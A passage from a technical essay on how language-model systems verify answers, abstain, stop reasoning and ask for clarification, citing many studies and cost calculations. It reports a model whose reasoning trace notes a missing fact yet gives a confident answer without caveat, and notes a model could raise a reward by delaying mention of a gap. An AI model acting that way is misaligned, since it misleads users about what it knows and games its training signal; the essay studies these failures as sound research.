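| Same model, short verdict | Fable 5.2 reads 150 tokens and returns 10 | 0.6*c* |
| Evidence checker | One search, one page of 2,500 tokens, a short verdict | 11*c* |
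| Brief reasoning | 1,024 tokens of analysis and a short verdict | 15*c* |
| Long reasoning | 13,000 tokens of analysis and a short verdict | 186*c* |

A long reasoning check costs slightly more than a minute of the user's time, at 180*c*.

### Coverage and risk after a check

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Coverage and selective risk are then

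$$\Phi = at + (1-a)f, \qquad R = \frac{(1-a)f}{\Phi}$$

If 70% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, coverage is 69% and risk falls from 30% to 8.7%. Requiring answers to pass a second check with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, squares the acceptance rates to 81% and 4%. Coverage is then 58% and risk is 2.1%.

The second check is less worthwhile than the first. For every 100 questions, the first withholds 24 wrong answers and 7 right ones, while the second withholds about 5 more wrong answers and 6 more right ones.

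The formula also gives the odds that a released answer is right:

$$\frac{1-R}{R} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Each independent check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 here. The result still depends on the starting odds. If a model is right only 24% of the time, as o4-mini was on SimpleQA, the same verifier leaves a risk of 41% at 37% coverage.

Some real verifiers come close to these rates. On hard maths problems, Zhao and colleagues' verifier accepted 86% of right solutions and 17% of wrong ones, though it checked each solution 20 times. Single checks by 2024 models could be much worse. On a set of solutions chosen to be difficult, GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the right ones and 69% of the wrong ones, which would reduce a 30% risk of error only to 28%. The reasoning model o1-preview accepted all the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones.

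Verifiers also differ in strictness. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends its answer with three to five claims, and a second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The system releases an answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a risk of 15.8% at 77% coverage, using about three calls per question. GPT-5.4 checked by GPT-5.4-mini had a risk of 2.4% at 43% coverage.

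The accuracy of the withheld answers implies that Haiku accepted about 84% of the right answers and just over half of the wrong ones, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 54% and 5%. If the study used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the 2.4% is only two errors in 85 answers, which is compatible with a true risk of up to 7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the verdicts of weaker pairs were no longer useful, and some pairs accepted answers that were less accurate than the ones they rejected.

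### When both checks make the same mistakes

Two checks help much less when both tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose that a quarter of the wrong answers are so plausible that any verifier accepts them 80% of the time, and that verifiers always reject the rest. A single check still accepts 20% of the wrong answers, so coverage and risk are 69% and 8.7% as before. But the wrong answers it accepts are all plausible ones, and a second check accepts 80% of those. Coverage falls to 61.5%, while risk falls only to 7.8%.

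In general, a second check lowers risk only if it accepts a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. If it accepted 90% of each, it would reduce coverage and leave the risk unchanged.

A majority vote among verifiers can raise the risk. In the same example, a majority of three verifiers accepts 97% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, which gives a risk of 9.0% at 75% coverage. Iyengar proves that extra votes raise the risk when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

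The best current models seem to share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

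$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.56, the three models were worth about 1.4. Ten judges built from older open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

Errors by the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by the open models, so mixing the two groups adds independent evidence, but it also adds weaker judges. A mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. These correlations were measured on preferences between responses and may differ for factual answers.

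Specialised judging models may not solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two of them were cheaper to run than general language models but made many of the same mistakes, so passing work from one kind of judge to the other gained little.

### Can a model check itself?

A verifier that shares errors with the answering model accepts more of its wrong answers, which raises *f*. For example, a model that has learned a wrong birthday is likely to accept that date when asked to check it. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of another model's wrong answers but 60% of its own. If it checks its own answers and 70% of them are right, risk is 22% at 81% coverage.

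Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all answers, which equals the drop in selective risk. The drop was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

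Newer reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Using a model from another company may no longer be enough to avoid shared errors. Lu and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters, but among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated about as strongly across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation between models from the same developer, but it also found higher correlation between more accurate models. A developer choosing a verifier should therefore measure *f* on wrong answers from the model that the verifier will check.

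Self-checks can still improve on a weak confidence score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the average log-probability of the answer's tokens gave Qwen-7B an error of 36.9% at 80% coverage on ARC-Challenge, and a self-check reduced this to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error fell from 44.4% to 39.5%. But the total log-probability, which needs no extra call, gave an even lower error of 37.5% on TruthfulQA. For two other models, the self-check made the ranking worse.

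### Verifying or sampling more

Instead of paying for a verifier, a developer could generate more answers and take the most common one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options at equal compute. If a system generates *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, and a check uses λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total compute in units of one solution is

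$$S(1+\lambda V)$$

Their fine-tuned verifier had a λ of 2, so eight solutions with 32 checks each take as much compute as 520 solutions.

At equal compute, voting was better than the verifier for most budgets. The verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to check them. On competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B needed 8 times as much compute with the verifier to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B needed 4 times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% gain.

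Verification helped more on harder problems, because extra votes stop helping once the model's most common answer is clear. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths exam, Singhi and colleagues' verifier had nearly twice the success rate of voting but used 256 times as much compute. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 200 solutions to each of 15 AIME problems and check them repeatedly. It solved eight problems this way, compared with four by voting among 200 solutions and three by voting among 1,000.

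Zhao and colleagues estimated that generating 200 solutions and checking each one 50 times would cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding poor solutions early would reduce this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would reduce it to $12.

Combining votes with a low-compute score avoids most of this overhead. With 32 solutions per problem, Montgomery and colleagues got 66.6% right on the 2025 AIME by voting and 60.8% by picking the solution with the highest score. Using both raised accuracy to 69.1% and took 2% more compute than voting. The combination also beat the reasoning verifier up to a budget of about 35 solutions.

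More recent results suggest that no fixed rule for allocating compute is best everywhere. Iyengar tested several, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best allocation in some setting. Choosing the allocation using a small batch of labelled answers came within 0.8 points of the best in every setting.

### What carries over to abstention

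Most of these comparisons measure how often a system picks a right answer and give no credit for abstaining. The token counts and acceptance rates also apply to abstention, but the 8-fold and 128-fold figures do not. A system must generate a right answer before it can pick one, but to abstain it only has to detect that its leading answer is probably wrong.

On one AIME problem tested by Zhao and colleagues, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer. The wrong answer's 62% agreement rate could pass a lenient threshold, but its verification score was only 36%. A system could have withheld it on that basis, even if none of the solutions had been right.

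Verifier scores can also show which questions are hard, which helps with abstaining but not with choosing between answers to the same question. On a set of software problems, Iyengar found that the model tended to solve problems with higher average scores more often. The scores separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.79 across all problems and 0.75 among solutions to the same problem. Comparisons based on choosing between answers may therefore understate how useful a verifier is for abstention.

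However, many systems generate another answer whenever the verifier rejects one, which is risky if the system is supposed to abstain. Suppose a model is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, judging each attempt independently. With one attempt, the system answers 69% of questions, and 8.7% of those answers are wrong. With up to three attempts, it answers 85% of questions, and 17% of those answers are wrong. With up to ten, it answers 97%, and 28% are wrong. The share of all questions answered correctly rises from 63% with one attempt to 70% with up to ten, so a test that counts only right answers would show an improvement.

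Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on maths and logic than on factual recall. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking someone's birthday from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A verifier is therefore more useful for factual questions if it can consult a source.

### Abstaining on the evidence

The published results for evidence checking are mixed. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) split scientific claims into conditions and used a small model to score how strongly each sentence of the evidence supported or contradicted each condition. On SciFact, a test of scientific claims, selective risk for six language models fell from about 60% at full coverage to 55–56% at 90% and 50–51% at 80%.

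A version of the system that skipped the evidence check and defaulted to "not enough information" scored 100%, which implies that every claim in the test had that label. The reported risk therefore measures only how often the system found support or contradiction where the labels recorded neither.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, abstaining made the released answers worse. All six models had a higher risk at 80% coverage than at full coverage, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. This may be because the confidence score uses only the condition with the clearest evidence, so one well-supported condition can hide doubts about the others.

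A system that searched for its own evidence did better, but it was tested on only 95 claims. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) reports a selective risk of 2.2% at 93.7% coverage, which is two errors in 89 answers. The overall accuracy of 91.6% seems to count the six abstentions as errors, so it doesn't show how many mistakes abstaining prevented. The system also had a worse AURC than the best retrieval method in the comparison.

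Finding a source doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text is insufficient. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that a judge model and a retrieval-based check both rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Releasing the answers that such a check rates as less suspect would raise the risk of error.

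Where a reliable database exists, a program can do some of the verification. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested ways of finding fabricated citations. A lookup program wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine citations on which it gave a verdict, compared with 15.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it gave no verdict on 14% of all citations. A developer could run the program on every citation and use a language model only for those left without a verdict.

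## Does longer reasoning make abstention more reliable?

A developer can also use extra compute for a longer reasoning trace. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether this helps a system decide when to abstain. In one, more reasoning made models more confident in their correct answers, which makes a confidence threshold more useful. In the other, models trained to reason abstained less often than similar models without that training, and longer traces generally made this worse.

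### Hard problems that have an answer

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They fixed the length of each reasoning trace, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and at the limit they made it answer. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the shortest traces would cost about 7*c* and the longest about 114*c*.

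The system released an answer only if the probability the model assigned to it passed a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. With a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the length of the trace. With a threshold of 0.95, short traces produced a few very accurate answers. Longer traces produced more answers, but the share that was right sometimes fell. Jurayj and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger number of problems answered. As the traces got longer, DeepSeek found more right answers, and its average confidence in them kept rising.

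The results were scored under three rules, all of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. An error scores 0 under "Exam" odds, −1 under "Jeopardy" odds and −20 under "High-Stakes" odds. For a well-calibrated model, the best confidence thresholds for answering would be 0, 50% and about 95%, respectively. The table uses invented results for 30 problems to show how the choice of rule changes which trace length scores better.

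| Trace | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Exam | Jeopardy | High-Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 17 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 14 | −43 |

Here the selective risk rises from 0% to 15%, but the longer trace is still much better unless errors are penalized very heavily. Under High-Stakes odds, a developer would need a stricter threshold to benefit from the longer trace.

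A confidence threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' Jeopardy scores. The two models did about equally well when they had to answer everything, but DeepSeek did much better under Jeopardy odds with long traces, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. A test that never penalises guessing would not have shown this difference. The study used only 30 problems, though, and its scores don't account for the number of tokens used.

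### Questions that cannot be answered as asked

All AIME problems have an answer, but many questions in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) don't. The researchers ran 20 models on 20 data sets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. This may be because nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training or depends on personal views, the user's meaning is unclear, or the context lacks a necessary detail. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing its weight. For three maths and science sets, the researchers made questions like this by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing ones.

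They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had trained further to create them:

| Model | Reasoning training | Right on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Yes | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Yes | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports a 24% average drop in abstention, measured in percentage points, with a drop of 20 points for the first pair and 28 for the second. Relative to the original rates, the drops are 30% and 39%. Whether the reasoning models make more errors overall depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If we count every answerable question a model didn't get right as an error, DeepSeek makes more errors than Llama when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable, and s1.1 makes more than Qwen when more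 than about 15% are.

These are only two pairs, and another reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, did better. It answered 80% of answerable questions correctly and abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, the same abstention rate as Llama 3.3.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the maximum length of s1.1's reasoning trace from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy increased, while abstention stayed flat on one set of school maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek showed a similar trade-off on two of four sets, but on the other two it usually stopped well before the limit. On science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on two maths sets its rate changed by no more than three percentage points. Developers can't assume from these results that lowering effort will make a model abstain more.

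A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to refine the judge and tested it on the rest. It agreed with their labels on 88% of those and found 83% of the abstentions. If it makes such errors equally often for every model, the measured gap between models is smaller than the real one.

However, the labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on general questions, so the check doesn't show how accurately the judge classifies responses from reasoning models or responses to the maths sets. The judge's instructions also included whether abstention was the right response, which could have influenced its verdicts. And it counted clarifying questions and corrections of false premises as abstentions, so the abstention rates include more than replies of "I don't know".

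### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

One of the shortened maths questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its trace, s1.1 repeatedly noted that the length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and gave 6√2 as its final answer without a caveat. This was clearly dishonest in the sense used here, because the trace contained the reason for doubt.

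Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice missing information and how often they abstain, in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Their version of DeepSeek R1 noticed missing information in 45% of cases but abstained in only 19%. Qwen3-30B noticed it in 53% and abstained in 21%. The leading closed and open models they tested abstained in 18.6% to 41.4% of cases.

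To close the gap, they trained the models to decide first whether a question contains enough information, and to stop there if it doesn't. The models first learned to imitate 1,091 example responses. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for right answers, correct abstentions and following their initial decision, and penalised them for abstaining on answerable questions. The table compares this training with simply prompting Qwen to check for missing information first.

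| Qwen3-30B | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Tokens when information was missing | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
| Training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

The prompt produced most of Qwen's gain. DeepSeek benefited more from training, which raised its abstention rate to 88.5%, compared with 52.7% for the prompt. After training, both models abstained in at least 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. Almost all of Qwen's remaining failures were therefore cases where it detected no gap, and making it abstain more reliably after detecting one can't fix those.

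At Fable 5.2's prices, the shorter responses would reduce the cost of a question with missing information from about 41*c* to 5*c*. The training also lowered the models' accuracy on answerable questions by 4 to 5 percentage points, mostly because they abstained on some of them. If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the training is worthwhile for DeepSeek when more than about 3% of questions lack information, and for Qwen when more than about 5% do.

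A model may also have usable information that never appears in its trace. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable maths problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end. So extra reasoning added evidence that a problem was unanswerable, even when the model went on to answer it.

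Sometimes the models in this study kept restating the problem or trying new approaches until they used up their 10,000 tokens, without reaching an answer. The researchers interrupted these traces at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces, the models correctly replied "I don't know" at at least one of those points.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They recruited 126 participants and kept the 83 who passed an attention check. Participants decided whether each of six questions was answerable, then typed either an answer or what was missing. The questions came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, whose maths problems each lack one necessary fact.

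People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. The reasoning models (4 to 32 billion parameters) all abstained less reliably than people, even though their prompt warned that information might be missing. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and the researchers estimated an 85% probability that they were longer. Versions of the models without reasoning training abstained more reliably and showed no clear difference in length.

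Response time is only a rough measure of human effort, so this comparison doesn't establish how people reason. The traces are more direct evidence that the models waste tokens, because the models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises whatever comes after that point:

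$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the trace, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero. Suppose the trace first mentions missing information in sentence 10. Abstaining right after that sentence earns 1, abstaining after 40 sentences earns 0.625, and giving an unsupported answer after 40 sentences earns 0.125.

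A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. The researchers found that the smaller models mentioned it at about the same point as before, and the largest mentioned it earlier. Another language model located the sentences that mentioned the gap, with a balanced accuracy of 87% on about 700 sentences that one of the researchers had labelled.

Training with SURE made traces 44% shorter on average. They fell from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions (53%) and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones (35%). At Fable 5.2's prices, the reasoning on an unanswerable question would cost about 8*c* instead of 18*c*.

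The size of the gain in abstention is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as 14.7%, but its results section reports a rise of 0.175 in the abstention rate, or 17.5 percentage points. The 14.7% can't be the same rise expressed as a relative increase, because the starting rate would have to be 119%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The researchers also trained models with two simpler rewards, one for correct outcomes alone and one that also penalised long traces. The token counts below are averages for four models. The other columns cover the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding its subjective and false-premise questions.

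| Reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Abstained when it should | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| Right outcomes only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |
| Right outcomes, with a length penalty | 243 | 84% | 64% |
| SURE | 591 | 77% | 72% |

Rewarding only correct outcomes raised abstention more than SURE did on these questions, although it shortened the reasoning traces by only 7%. A model can therefore reason at length and still abstain. SURE's main advantages are that it uses about half as many tokens and preserves more correct answers.

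### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

Longer reasoning can also change how confident a model is in its answers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in scientific statements. For statements from the IPCC's climate reports, the model's average overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. For statements from the cancer research agency IARC, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. These figures compare the model's judgments with the experts' stated confidence, so they don't directly show how often its answers were wrong.

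*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Between low and high reasoning, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because every answer to these questions was wrong, any rise in confidence makes calibration worse. A confidence threshold might still work as well as before if confidence in right answers rose even more, as it may have in Jurayj and colleagues' study.

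*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite effect on tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, models with short traces found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while models with long traces became less confident. One possible reason is that a model looking for more solutions finds what its first attempt missed, whereas arguing at length for a single answer may only make the model more confident in it.

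### Does missing information explain the conflict?

The two main studies would be consistent if longer reasoning helped with hard questions and hurt when information was missing. More reasoning can solve a hard AIME problem, but it can't determine a ladder's length that the question omits, and each further attempt gives the model another chance to invent one. Differences between the models are less likely to explain the disagreement, since both studies used a version of s1 and a model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

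But the studies also measured different things. Jurayj and colleagues used an outside threshold to withhold answers, while Kirichenko and colleagues counted how often models abstained on their own. Such a threshold might have blocked the ladder answer.

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) monitored how confident 12 reasoning models were in trial answers during the trace, and stopped the models when this signal suggested unusual uncertainty. Depending on the question set, this method caught 19% to 62% of the questions with missing information or other flaws, and wrongly stopped the models on 2% to 20% of the sound ones. Confidence therefore gives some warning of missing information, but it misses many cases and doesn't transfer well between question sets.

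The type of question is therefore only part of the explanation. Models can also become more overconfident on hard but answerable questions, and the probe results show that long reasoning can make missing information easier to detect. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that longer reasoning often gives a system more to base its decision on, but models trained mainly to produce right answers tend not to use it to abstain. Training that rewards abstention can change this without shortening the reasoning trace.

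Developers rarely know in advance which questions are hard and which lack information, so it makes sense to check for missing information first. Gu and colleagues' models did this in about 350 tokens. A developer could then reserve long reasoning traces for the questions that pass this check.

### Deciding when to stop

A system can also monitor the reasoning trace and end it when further reasoning seems unlikely to help. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Dynasor stops when the model's intermediate answers agree, and DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. Their own method stops when a probe indicates that the question is unanswerable, then prompts the model to abstain rather than make assumptions. The table gives averages over five models on difficult maths problems.

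| Method | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Tokens on unanswerable problems | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 35% | 4,382 | 66% |
| DEER | 44% | 3,031 | 64% |
| Dynasor | 55% | 2,132 | 62% |
| Probe | 73% | 2,502 | 65% |

All three methods raised abstention while using fewer tokens. The probe was the most effective and lost only about one right answer in a hundred. But it needs access to the model's activations and examples of unanswerable problems. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar questions. When Xie and colleagues set a similar probe's threshold on school maths problems and applied it to other maths tests, the probe wrongly stopped 31% to 41% of sound questions on the two least similar tests.

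Xie and colleagues' method searches the reasoning trace for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of phrases found so far by the length of the trace, and it stops the reasoning if the result exceeds a limit. To set the limit, a developer runs the model on answerable questions, records the highest value in each trace, and picks a limit that only about 5% of those traces exceed. This step requires no examples of unanswerable questions.

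The method caught 49% to 75% of flawed questions and wrongly stopped 3% to 6% of sound ones. It cut token use on flawed questions by 41% to 70%. A simple limit on trace length was much less reliable. It caught 9% to 62% of flawed questions, and on one set it wrongly stopped 21% of sound ones.

The phrase method works only if the model's uncertainty shows in the wording of its trace, and it can't help when a trace ends before the first check. It also requires the full trace, which OpenAI hides from developers, so only the provider could use it on such models.

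A stopping rule also has to detect when the model is making no progress on a hard question. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. The model answers when its confidence passes the upper threshold and gives up when it falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so a model that isn't becoming more confident soon has to stop.

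The developer chooses an acceptable risk level, and the method uses labelled questions to set both thresholds. Giving up counts as a mistake if further reasoning would have led to the right answer. No single confidence signal saved the most tokens at every risk level. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) therefore also uses labelled questions to choose among several stopping rules, picking the one that uses the fewest tokens while meeting the risk limit.

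Early stopping doesn't always beat simpler ways of saving compute. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) simulated a system that takes a majority vote among up to 16 traces and stops those whose confidence drops. On MATH-500, running fewer traces to the end gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

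## When should a system ask the user for clarification?

In the earlier question about a dog's dose, the model cannot work out the dog's weight however much computation it uses, but the user can supply it in seconds. Asking the user would not help with Adam Kalai's birthday, which the user doesn't know but a search may find.

Reasoning models often spend compute on missing details. When Tsvilodub and colleagues told small reasoning models that a task was very important, their traces grew by 293 tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones, so the models added more reasoning to the questions where it was less likely to help.

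### What a question is worth

A system should ask when the expected saving in errors is worth more than the user's time plus the extra model turn. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a calculation. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user means θ, and *U*(θ, *a*) the benefit of action *a* if they do. The value of acting now is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

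and the value of a question *q* is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where *y* is a possible reply and $b_y$ contains the probabilities after that reply. The system asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, or acts at once if no question is worth its cost.

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. As in earlier examples, a wrong answer costs $5 and an abstention costs $0.50. The user takes 15 seconds to reply, which is worth $0.125 at $30 an hour. Writing a 20-token question and rereading the exchange adds about 0.7*c*, or $0.002 on Claude Fable 5.2. The question costs about $0.13 in total, nearly all of it the user's time. The table gives the expected cost of each option.

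| Chance of being right once the meaning is clear | Answer the likelier reading | Abstain | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| 95% | $2.15 | $0.50 | $0.38 |
| 70% | $2.90 | $0.50 | $0.63 |

In the last row, asking is pointless because even after the reply, the system would be only 70% likely to be right and would abstain anyway. A question has value only if some reply would change what the system does. Here, asking beats abstaining if the system is more than about 93% likely to be right once it knows what the user meant.

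If the model always knows the answer once the meaning is clear, the system should ask for clarification when an error costs more than about $0.32. Otherwise, it should answer based on the more likely interpretation.

The system can also answer both readings of an ambiguous question. Another 50 output tokens cost $0.002 and take the user a few seconds to read, which is less of a burden than a clarifying question. This works when a name could refer to two people, but not when an agent has to book one flight.

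Dong and colleagues use a language model to make the estimates. The model proposes questions with a fixed set of replies, assigns probabilities to what the user might want, and revises them for each possible reply. Three questions with two replies each need at least six extra calls. At *c* per call, six calls cost $0.017, still much less than the cost of the user's 15 seconds.

In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method needs no such threshold, but someone still has to set the penalties for errors and questions.

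### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to have the model judge the question directly. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of predicting which questions human raters had marked as ambiguous. The best was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. One explanation they give, which doesn't depend on the model they used (PaLM, from 2022), is that almost any question is ambiguous to someone. For example, people who ask "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually want to know the country, but a fan who lives in that country may want the cities.

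A system can also decide whether to ask by writing *k* readings of the question and sampling *m* answers to each, which takes *k* × *m* runs. This can separate two causes of disagreement that look the same in ordinary repeated sampling. Suppose a model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday gives one date in 60% of its samples and another in 40%. There may be two Adam Kalais, and the model always gives the first date for one and the second for the other. Or the model may give the same 60/40 mixture whichever man the question names. The entropy is 0.67 in both cases, but a clarifying question helps only in the first case.

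If *A* is the answer and *D* the reading, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(A) = \underbrace{H(A\mid D)}_{\text{within readings}} + \underbrace{I(A;D)}_{\text{between readings}}$$

If the model knows the date for each of the two readings, all 0.67 of the uncertainty lies between readings, and the system should ask the user which one they meant. If the model gives the same uncertain mixture of dates under both readings, all of the uncertainty lies within readings, and the system should abstain or search. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires several sampled answers per reading. With only one (*m* = 1), the within-reading part is always zero, so the model's ignorance can be mistaken for ambiguity in the question.

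Cole and colleagues drew ten samples from PaLM, each giving one reading of the question and one answer. Agreement among the samples therefore reflects uncertainty about both the question's meaning and the answer, but it still helped the system decide which questions to answer. Its AUROC was 0.83 on clear questions and 0.82 on ambiguous ones, while the AUROC for the probability of the answer's text fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Three samples were enough for agreement to reach 0.77 on the ambiguous questions. With a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, the system could answer 53% of ambiguous questions at 80% accuracy using agreement, compared with 27% using text probability.

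However, an answer counts as right in these figures if it fits any accepted reading, so a system could score well while confidently answering a question the user didn't mean to ask.

Generating five answers for each of five readings costs about 25*c*, or $0.07, and this cost applies to clear questions too. In the 60/40 example, asking instead of guessing saves $1.87. If the method caught every ambiguous question, it would save money overall when more than about 4% of questions were ambiguous.

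### Choosing the right question

Once a system detects that information is missing, it still has to identify what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses problems that each become solvable with one more fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. The model has to pick a question from a list that would settle the answer, which in this case is how many eggs Janet started with. Some planning problems need no question, and the list includes that option.

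The problems cover logic, planning and school maths, with the maths written either in words or as equations. The table shows how often models picked a correct question when given no worked examples.

| System | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
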